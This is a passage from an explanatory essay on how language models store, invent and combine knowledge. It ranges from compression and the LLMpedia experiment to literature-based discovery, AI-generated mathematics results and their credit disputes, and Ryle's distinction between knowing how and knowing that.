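For Kepler, the model is his laws and the shape of each planet's orbit, and the remaining data are starting positions and small deviations. For the stenographer, the model is the list of abbreviations, and the remaining data are the whole catalogue in shorthand. In both cases, the model and remaining data together are shorter than the original catalogue. If someone scrambled Brahe's catalogue so that every position was wrong, the shorthand would shorten it just as well, because it depends only on how astronomers write. Kepler's laws would be useless for it, because they exploit a pattern in how the planets move.

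Queloz and Beckmann conclude that people should ask what kind of structure a compressor has found. Even gzip finds some structure, namely which strings tend to recur, so researchers can use it to generate crude text or images. A language model might have found patterns in which words go together, in grammar, or in whatever the text describes. Queloz and Beckmann consider grammar a deep structure in its own right, so this isn't a simple choice between "mere compression" and "real understanding".

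In "Understanding as Compression", the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld goes further and equates understanding with compression. By Queloz and Beckmann's account, he holds that a person understands something to the extent that she has a compact representation that she can use to generate useful information about it. They reply that understanding is having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are connected. Such a model allows prediction, and whatever you can predict you needn't store separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding, which they call its "representational shadow".

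These views are closer than their slogans suggest. Wilkenfeld's requirement that the information be useful could exclude the stenographer, whose shorthand doesn't help anyone find Venus next month. But one of Queloz and Beckmann's examples does show that shorter isn't always better. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which is much harder to reason with. Total length explains the difficulty, because the shorter list of symbols makes the formulas longer.

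Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives an example of compression that goes too far. If lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line might have started a forest fire, "one of those four" is a compact explanation that covers every case, but it leaves out which one caused this fire. Useful compression has to keep enough detail to explain the case at hand.

If Queloz and Beckmann are right, nobody can infer a model's understanding from how well it predicts. Better evidence comes from how it handles hard new problems and what-if questions, and from whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Its internal workings can also provide evidence. In the Dallas and Austin example, the Anthropic researchers found a small piece of structure about American states inside the model.

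They also expect that a system trained only to predict will end up with "opaque understanding", which is accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow. Humans have to explain themselves to colleagues and students, which pushes them towards a few memorable principles. On this view, being unable to state the principle behind an answer would count less against a model than against a student.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

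*LLMpedia*, the project in which GPT-5-mini wrote an article on the Library of Congress, gives an unusually direct view of what a lossy store contains. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models each write an encyclopedia from its weights, without web access. They started each model with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked it to mark other subjects in the article that deserved their own articles. Their software removed general terms such as "engineer", merged duplicates such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", and queued the remaining subjects. The model then wrote those articles, which supplied more subjects for the queue.

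GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles in this way, and models from Meta and DeepSeek wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million, and the whole project cost around $3,500 in OpenAI fees. Unlike an ordinary quiz, the method isn't limited to what the question writer thought to ask.

Saeed and Razniewski checked a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles against Wikipedia, which covered the subjects of 567 of them. They had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extract up to ten factual claims from each article and compare them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. For the 567 articles with a Wikipedia counterpart, it marked 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as unverifiable, meaning that the Wikipedia article neither supported nor contradicted them.

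The figures change with the number of links between an article and Vannevar Bush:

| Links from the starting subject | Subjects covered by Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

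The first row is based on only ten articles, and each of the others on a sample of 200. Distance from Vannevar Bush presumably matters because it leads to more obscure subjects. The three models' encyclopedias show a similar pattern. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three, and Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims on those shared subjects, against 78.6% in a separate sample that wasn't limited to them. This is what one would expect if a model stores best what its training corpus repeats most.

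Saeed and Razniewski think the low rate of refuted claims means that the model isn't saying more false things about obscure subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover what it knows. They may be partly right. They also checked articles against a list of vetted websites, which had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia lacks. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects, so GPT-5-mini does know a fair amount that isn't in Wikipedia.

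But an invented detail will usually be marked unverifiable. If a model makes up the birthplace of a minor professor and Wikipedia doesn't mention where she was born, nothing contradicts it. Going by these verdicts, the share of false claims in the random sample could be anywhere from 1.2% to 31.7%. The sample also leaves out any subject the model invented, since Wikipedia has no article on it. In *LLMPEDIA*, a shorter paper that presents the website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that unverifiable claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible invention and that "the evidence cannot tell". In their example, the annual meeting of a society for computational linguistics, Wikipedia left six of ten claims unverifiable, and the vetted websites supported five of the six. That result is encouraging, but it covers one well-documented conference and may not be typical.

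The automatic judge is another weak point. One person checked 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the supported ones, 93.9% of the unverifiable ones and 81.8% of the refuted ones. The person also agreed with seven of ten refuted verdicts from the websites. Saeed and Razniewski say these errors largely cancel out, which is roughly true in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full results, however, unverifiable claims outnumber refuted ones by about 25 to 1. The person disagreed with two of the 33 unverifiable verdicts, and if the same share of all unverifiable claims were actually false, the refuted rate would more than double.

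In a preliminary test of 500 GPT-5-mini articles with the same settings, the same judge refuted 4.5% of claims, more than twice the rate at any distance in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which makes the 1.2% figure hard to rely on, but the finding that support falls for obscure subjects looks solid.

### Why a lossy store invents details and a library does not

Suppose a training corpus mentions a minor bridge engineer once, in a sentence that gives his birth year as 1871. A model that can estimate when he worked could narrow the year to about 32 possibilities, and would need another 5 bits to record the right one. That is little for one engineer, but the corpus mentions millions of people this obscure, each with a birthplace, a school and an employer, and the model can store only a tenth of a bit per training token on average. It will probably store the general pattern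 of engineers' lives but not his birth year.

When someone asks for the year, the model still produces one, because it works by generating a likely next token. The answer will be something like 1868, which fits the period and has about a 1 in 32 chance of being right. The sentence will look exactly like one about a year the model did retain.

In arithmetic coding, a decoder running a language model reproduces a text exactly from the bits saved when the text was compressed. Given random bits instead, the same decoder produces fluent text that nobody wrote. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random does the equivalent, with random numbers in place of the saved bits. Setting it to choose the most likely word every time removes the randomness but doesn't supply the missing bits.

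When a library loses a book, the reader goes without an answer. The remaining books contain plenty of mistakes, but a person made each of them. An encyclopedia is lossy too, but editors who don't know an engineer's birth year leave it out. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* did include an invented photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, but an editor put her there on purpose. Losing information leads to invention only when a machine produces a complete answer whether or not it has kept the details, as the photocopier did with the three rooms.

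Developers can train models to say that they don't know, but this works only as far as a model can distinguish what it retained from what merely sounds right. Models vary greatly in this ability. Chen and colleagues found a large difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 when they compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Giving the model a search engine is a more reliable way to get the engineer's birth year right, because the missing information is then in the text it reads.

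Reasoning helps less with facts such as birth years, because a model can't derive them the way it can work out a sum it never stored. When Saeed and Razniewski let GPT-5-mini reason a little longer before writing, the share of claims that the judge refuted rose from 4.5% to 8.2%, which they attribute to extra speculative detail.

A model working from memory has almost certainly kept the common advice about ibuprofen and the kidneys, but it is much less likely to have kept the exact dose limit for a rare combination of medicines.

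## Synthesis: conclusions that no single source states

A statement that no source contains may be false, as when a model invents an engineer's birth year, but it can also be true and useful. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a useful one by reading medical articles on two subjects that no author had discussed together.

In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. A few researchers had reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous, or thick, and others had found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous. Anyone who knew both facts might have wondered whether fish oil would help. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on the blood and Raynaud's. Their citations did not show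 that the two groups were related.

Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Popper had argued that libraries contain knowledge that nobody knows, and *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) cites him for the idea that people can explore this knowledge and make discoveries in it.

### The A-B-C method

Swanson called the disease C, the possible treatment A, and whatever connects them B. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes *EpiphaNet*'s starting point as the way Swanson reached fish oil, which went roughly like this:

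1. Search the literature on the disease (C) for unusual features, such as thick blood. These are candidates for B.
2. Search the literature on B for articles that don't mention the disease, and look for something that changes B. This gives A, which here is fish oil.
3. Check that the articles on A and C don't cite each other, and that no other article cites them together. If one does, somebody may already have noticed the connection.
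4. Read the articles and decide whether A might really affect C.

A researcher who already suspects a particular A can start from A and C and look only for the B that joins them. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program for this called ARROWSMITH, which lists the words that appear in both the titles of articles about A and the titles of articles about C, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeated the fish-oil search in a similar way and found 4,554 terms in the titles on Raynaud's and 1,059 in those on fish oil. Only 27 appeared in both, including "blood viscosity".

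A computer can do the comparison easily, but judging whether the link it finds is real is harder. Aspirin lowers fever and pneumonia causes fever, yet aspirin doesn't cure pneumonia. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that a chain from A to B to C proves nothing and present it only as a reason to investigate.

Swanson later reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients at Albany Medical College. The researchers concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. In their full 1989 paper, they found the benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by an underlying disease. The trial was small, but it supported a hypothesis that Swanson had formed without seeing a patient.

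Swanson and Smalheiser list six more examples. In one, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than 12 groups of medical researchers later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements. In another, doctors had evidence that the painkiller indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found reason to think it might also worsen patients' cognitive problems.

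The method still needed someone who could recognise a good candidate. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used a program to rank everything that shared connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared connections, and 1,512th under a more elaborate score. Doctors already knew some of the higher-ranked connections, but anyone working down the list would still have had a lot to read before reaching fish oil. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) replicated Swanson's discovery with methods meant to support a human searcher.

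There may be many more such connections, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the literature:

pairs of specialties = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and two thousand make 1,999,000. Nobody can be an expert in both specialties for more than a handful of those pairs. Every fact in Swanson's argument was on the shelves of a good medical library, but the library could not have combined them. Swanson, who was not a physician, could do so with the help of a short program.

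### Three grades of synthesis

People often use "synthesis" for anything that draws on several sources. It is more useful to separate three grades, which the fish-oil case illustrates.

| Grade | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Fish oil makes blood less viscous | At least one source states the conclusion |
| Joining known facts | Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's | No source states the conclusion, but published facts together suggest it |
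| New result | Fish oil delayed spasms in a trial | Published facts don't settle the question, so somebody has to do an experiment, a calculation or a proof |

It is hard to tell from the output alone how original a conclusion is, because a summary of an obscure paper looks like a discovery to anyone who hasn't read the paper. A checker has to search the older literature for the conclusion, including under other names, and then for the findings it combines. The checker also needs to know what the model had access to, including its training corpus, the documents users gave it and any web pages it opened. The best test is a question that was still open when the model's training ended. The answer's truth has to be checked separately, because an original answer can be wrong.

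In medicine, combining known facts is clearly different from producing a new result, because the combination usually yields a hypothesis that still has to be tested in a trial. The difference is less clear in mathematics, where every theorem follows from axioms that anyone can look up. In a sense all proofs combine known facts, and combining two old ideas can settle a question completely. A better measure in mathematics is how hard the combination was to find, judged by how many good mathematicians had looked for it.

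### Patel's challenge

Swanson could read only a small part of the medical literature, while a language model has trained on a great deal of it. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that have memorised so much haven't made new connections. LeCun answered the question two years later. Patel's example, noticing that two things cause the same symptom and seeing a possible cure, could have been Swanson's.

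One explanation is that models lack the ability to connect stored facts, and another is that nobody asks them to. Claude 3.5 Haiku joined two facts to get from Dallas to Austin, but the question told it where to start. Nobody asks about fish oil and Raynaud's without already suspecting a link. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggested running a model in the background to pick pairs of stored facts and look for connections, while another model throws out the bad ones. He expected nearly all the pairs to be worthless, so the search would be expensive. Fish oil's rank of 1,025th suggests he was right.

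These explanations lead to different predictions. If models mainly lack a prompt, they should be able to make new connections when given a specific problem. Many people have now tried this, and the first famous success turned out to be a solution the model had found in existing literature.

### Solutions that GPT-5 looked up

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each one open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

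The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how quickly the claim was shown to be false. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

By the test above, GPT-5 had returned conclusions that sources already stated, but it had searched well. Mathematicians who solve a problem often don't know that Erdős posed it and may describe it in quite different words, so a keyword search can easily miss the paper. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks literature searches like this are the most immediate use of AI in his field. People at the company that made the model mistook the search results for discoveries, because a correct solution to a problem marked "open" looks the same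 whether the model found it in a paper or worked it out.

### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, in which several agents running on Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, was one of the first outside scientists to test it, using a question his group had already answered but not published.

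Penadés's group wanted to know how nearly identical pieces of DNA had got into very different species of bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and a given tail usually fits only certain species. The pieces of DNA spread by making their own heads and taking tails from phages. After years of work, the group had found that these heads can pick up tails from phages that infect other species, and each new tail lets the DNA into a new kind of bacterium.

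The co-scientist took two days to produce a ranked list of hypotheses from a short description of the problem, and the top one was essentially the group's answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it didn't. News reports contrasted the two days with the ten years his group had taken.

New Scientist reported the following month that the system had more help than this suggested. The co-scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the group whose title said that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. When the paper was published, the researchers thought the tails could come only from phages in the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the information was already in print and that the system had put it together.

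So the co-scientist combined known facts, and the inference it had to make was smaller than the first reports implied. It went beyond search, since the answer wasn't in the 2023 paper. The comparison with ten years of work is unfair to the group, who spent much of that time establishing the facts the system started from and confirming the hypothesis by experiment. The result is also a single success, chosen partly because the answer was known. Penadés told the BBC that the system's list included a hypothesis his group had never considered and had begun to test. That test will be better evidence, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed the hypothesis.

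### Old tools in new proofs

Mathematics has since become the main testing ground, because checking a proof takes fewer resources than running a trial. An early study that reported its failures used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes programs, a scorer grades what they produce, and the model improves on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. It fell short on the other eight.

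In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model went further and disproved Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used known tools that nobody had thought to apply to the problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress probably because they believed the conjecture and so hadn't looked hard for a counterexample.

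On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time from GPT-6 Astra, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The one that best illustrates joining concerns *groups*, collections of operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra's paper showed that at least one isn't. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the paper's key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later one, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

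This is close to what Patel asked for. Both papers were public, but the people who knew them best had not combined them in this way, and doing so settled a well-known question. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less impressed after studying the proof, because the two papers showed that humans had still been making progress. OpenAI had first announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least ten years, but later changed the wording.

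Another of the ten results improved the best estimate of how densely balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised a crucial argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with Henry Cohn, which OpenAI's paper hadn't credited. He accused the company of plagiarism. No journal or integrity body has ruled on the accusation, as Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) points out. The estimate is new either way, but a reader who didn't know the 2016 paper would have credited Astra with that paper's argument too. Parametric memory makes this mistake easy because it keeps no record of sources.

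### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies choose which successes to announce. As Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, drawing largely on a lecture by Tao, readers therefore don't know how many problems a model failed on, how much the successes cost, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of each solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom also place solutions on a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in a way that can amount to real research.

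To get a fairer measure, Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom built a test from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it does get a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

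GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. In further attempts, some with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Conjecture, roughly | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: if all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
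| 74: a network can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts are very nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: the sums of pairs from n whole numbers involve many more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: a network with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a certain family of network problems | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

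Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős thought the largest of n such numbers had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like if n is large enough.

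Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. Take a network of n dots joined by lines, and a tree, which is a connected network without loops, that has k dots. The conjecture is that any network with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains the tree. For a tree with three dots this is obvious. If no two lines meet, each uses up two dots of its own, so there can be at most n/2 lines. Astra's general proof, which Bloom calls "surprisingly short and elegant", puts the dots in every possible order and counts the lines from the first dot in each. If the network has m lines, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, and Astra showed that

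2m(n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2)n!

where C counts the cases in which a certain part of the ordering contains the tree. If the network has no copy of the tree, C is zero, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

As far as Bloom knew, nobody had published a solution to any of these problems. He had been wrong about this for ten problems the year before, but few people had worked on most of those, whereas experts have studied most of the 68 for decades and would probably have noticed a solution. Astra's four proofs for problem 126 also used three different arguments, which would be odd if it was repeating one it had memorised. The library of papers probably doesn't explain Astra's success either. When Epoch AI gave models the same library in an earlier test on open conjectures, their accuracy didn't change.

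These five count as new results, and they go well beyond search. LeCun's claim that models can't find new solutions to new problems doesn't hold for Astra working with Lean. But Astra failed on the other 63, including 56 that it attempted between two and five times. Bloom warns that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that experts need time to judge how much is new. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques.

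### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation.

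The best outside evidence for the release comes from the 68 Erdős problems, because Epoch AI had chosen them beforehand. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of them as solved, many in OpenAI's release. Every model Epoch had tested was trained before the solutions appeared.

Evidence for the rest is less complete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. A Lean proof settles whether the argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results.

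OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's count in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that its own audit found it. Three withdrawals out of 722 is few, but nobody can have properly checked most of the other papers in that time.

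Mathematicians who have read some of the papers disagree about their quality. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. An expert who can't follow a proof can't easily say whether it is a new idea or a rearrangement of old ones, even if Lean has confirmed that it is correct.

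Some questions in the release were so specific, or went so much against what experts believed, that some mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, this would bear on Patel's challenge more directly than the proofs do, since he asked why models don't notice things. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures only problem solving, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

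### When the missing source may be a user's chat

A company whose users discuss unpublished work with its models may no longer be able to find out whether a result is new just by checking the published literature.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the company's claim that an internal model proved that solutions can break down in finite time. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem and using OpenAI's products. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. Its blog post also said that de-identified data from their use was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that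 it couldn't rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* reports that OpenAI gave The New York Times a firmer statement soon afterwards.

Anthropic met the same problem later that month, when it announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a *reverse transcriptase*, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of them for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 and narrowed those to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial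 system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. He also said that more than a year earlier his group had found what Anthropic called Claude's main contribution. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists couldn't see those transcripts.

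Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude's agents did more than retrieve a stored answer. The DNA sequences were in public databases, much as Swanson's two facts were in the library, but nobody had told the agents which pattern to look for. Even so, Mestre's group would have been first, and the discovery would be new only to the published record. No one yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

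Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't inspect the training corpus or the prompts. Anthropic could help by letting an independent auditor search the training data for Mestre's unpublished findings and by publishing the instructions it gave the agents.

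## Answering in context

The person with kidney disease and a sore knee needs only a few facts about paracetamol and ibuprofen, but a pharmacist who knew all of those facts could still give them bad advice.

She has to notice which details matter. If he mentions his "water tablets", he is taking a diuretic, and a diuretic together with ibuprofen puts more strain on the kidneys than either does alone. The brand of his knee support makes no difference. She also has to ask for what he leaves out, such as how advanced the kidney disease is and whether he is taking a cold remedy that already contains paracetamol. Some of the advice she knows will conflict. The leaflet in the box may advise against ibuprofen for everyone with kidney disease, while some doctors allow a short course if the disease is mild. An anti-inflammatory gel also puts much less of the drug into the blood than a tablet does.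 She has to recognise when to send him to someone else. If the knee is hot and swollen and he has a fever, the joint may be infected, and he should go to hospital that day.

*Answering in context* means fitting an answer to a particular case, including details that no document describes. A good medical library contains every warning in the previous paragraph, along with thousands that don't apply to this customer. Philosophers disagree about whether picking out the relevant ones only requires knowing more facts.

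### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which one fits the position or can't work out how to apply it.

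Ryle's opponents, whom he calls intellectualists, hold that acting intelligently means considering the right truths and then acting on them. His main argument against them is a regress. One version, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, has four premises:

1. Whenever you do something, you use your knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
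3. To use your knowledge of a fact, you must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something you do.

Suppose the pharmacist advises her customer. She must know how to do that, so she must first consider some fact. But considering a fact is also something she does, so she must know how to do that too, which means first considering another fact, and so on without end. She could therefore never give the advice. Pharmacists do give advice, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects the one that equates knowing how with knowing a fact.

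A librarian who wrote a guide to which book suits which problem would run into the same difficulty. Readers would have to know when the guide applied to them, and a guide to the guide would not help, because they would have to know when that one applied too.

Ryle thinks that even knowing a fact takes some skill. Someone might memorise a table of road distances that includes the distance from Oxford to Henley. But if you tell him how far Nettlebed, a village on that road, is from Henley, and he can't work out how far it is from Oxford, Ryle would say he no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Ryle contrasts the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession". By this standard, GPT-4 had only museum-possession of some facts about celebrities' parents, since it could name Tom Cruise's mother but often couldn't name her son. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to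 workshop-possession when it identified Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out that the state was Texas.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim.

They answer the regress by limiting the first premise to things people do on purpose. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. People often consider a fact without meaning to, as when a driver brakes at a red light without deciding to think about the light. If considering a fact doesn't require knowing how to consider it, the regress stops after one step.

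The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way, defended by Brian Weatherson and others, to restart the regress argument against intellectualism. A good pharmacist may think of diuretics as soon as she sees a customer's swollen ankles. She doesn't decide to, but the thought is still intelligent, and a worse pharmacist would have thought of something irrelevant. If all intelligent performances require know-how, including unintended ones, the intellectualist again needs to explain how the right fact came to mind.

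The other common objection is that knowing the fact doesn't seem to be enough. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You now know of a way for you to swim, but you would still sink. Intellectualists usually reply that you have to know the fact in a practical way, which watching a swimmer doesn't give you. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it is know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical way of knowing to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their claim seriously.

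These views have much the same consequence for a complete library, one that stated every fact anybody knows. If Ryle is right, the library would lack know-how because no collection of statements amounts to it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the library might well state the fact that a swimmer knows, but a reader who learned it from the page would know it in the wrong way and might still be unable to swim. So neither view undermines premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that libraries have no general capability.

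A language model is harder to classify. It makes trillions of predictions, which the training program corrects, and this is closer to what Ryle calls discipline than to memorising a list of facts. Ryle distinguishes two forms of discipline. A trainer drills a circus seal until it performs its tricks blindly, while an army recruit who learns to read maps can use a map of somewhere new. To find out which form a model's training resembles, you have to test it on something it has never practised.

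### One grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so models learn next to nothing about it in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models material on Kalamang in the prompt, including a word list, translated sentences and passages from a linguist's 500-page grammar, and had them translate new sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which compares short runs of letters in a translation with those in a reference translation and gives 100 for a perfect match.

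*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, and a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Google later put the whole book in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1.

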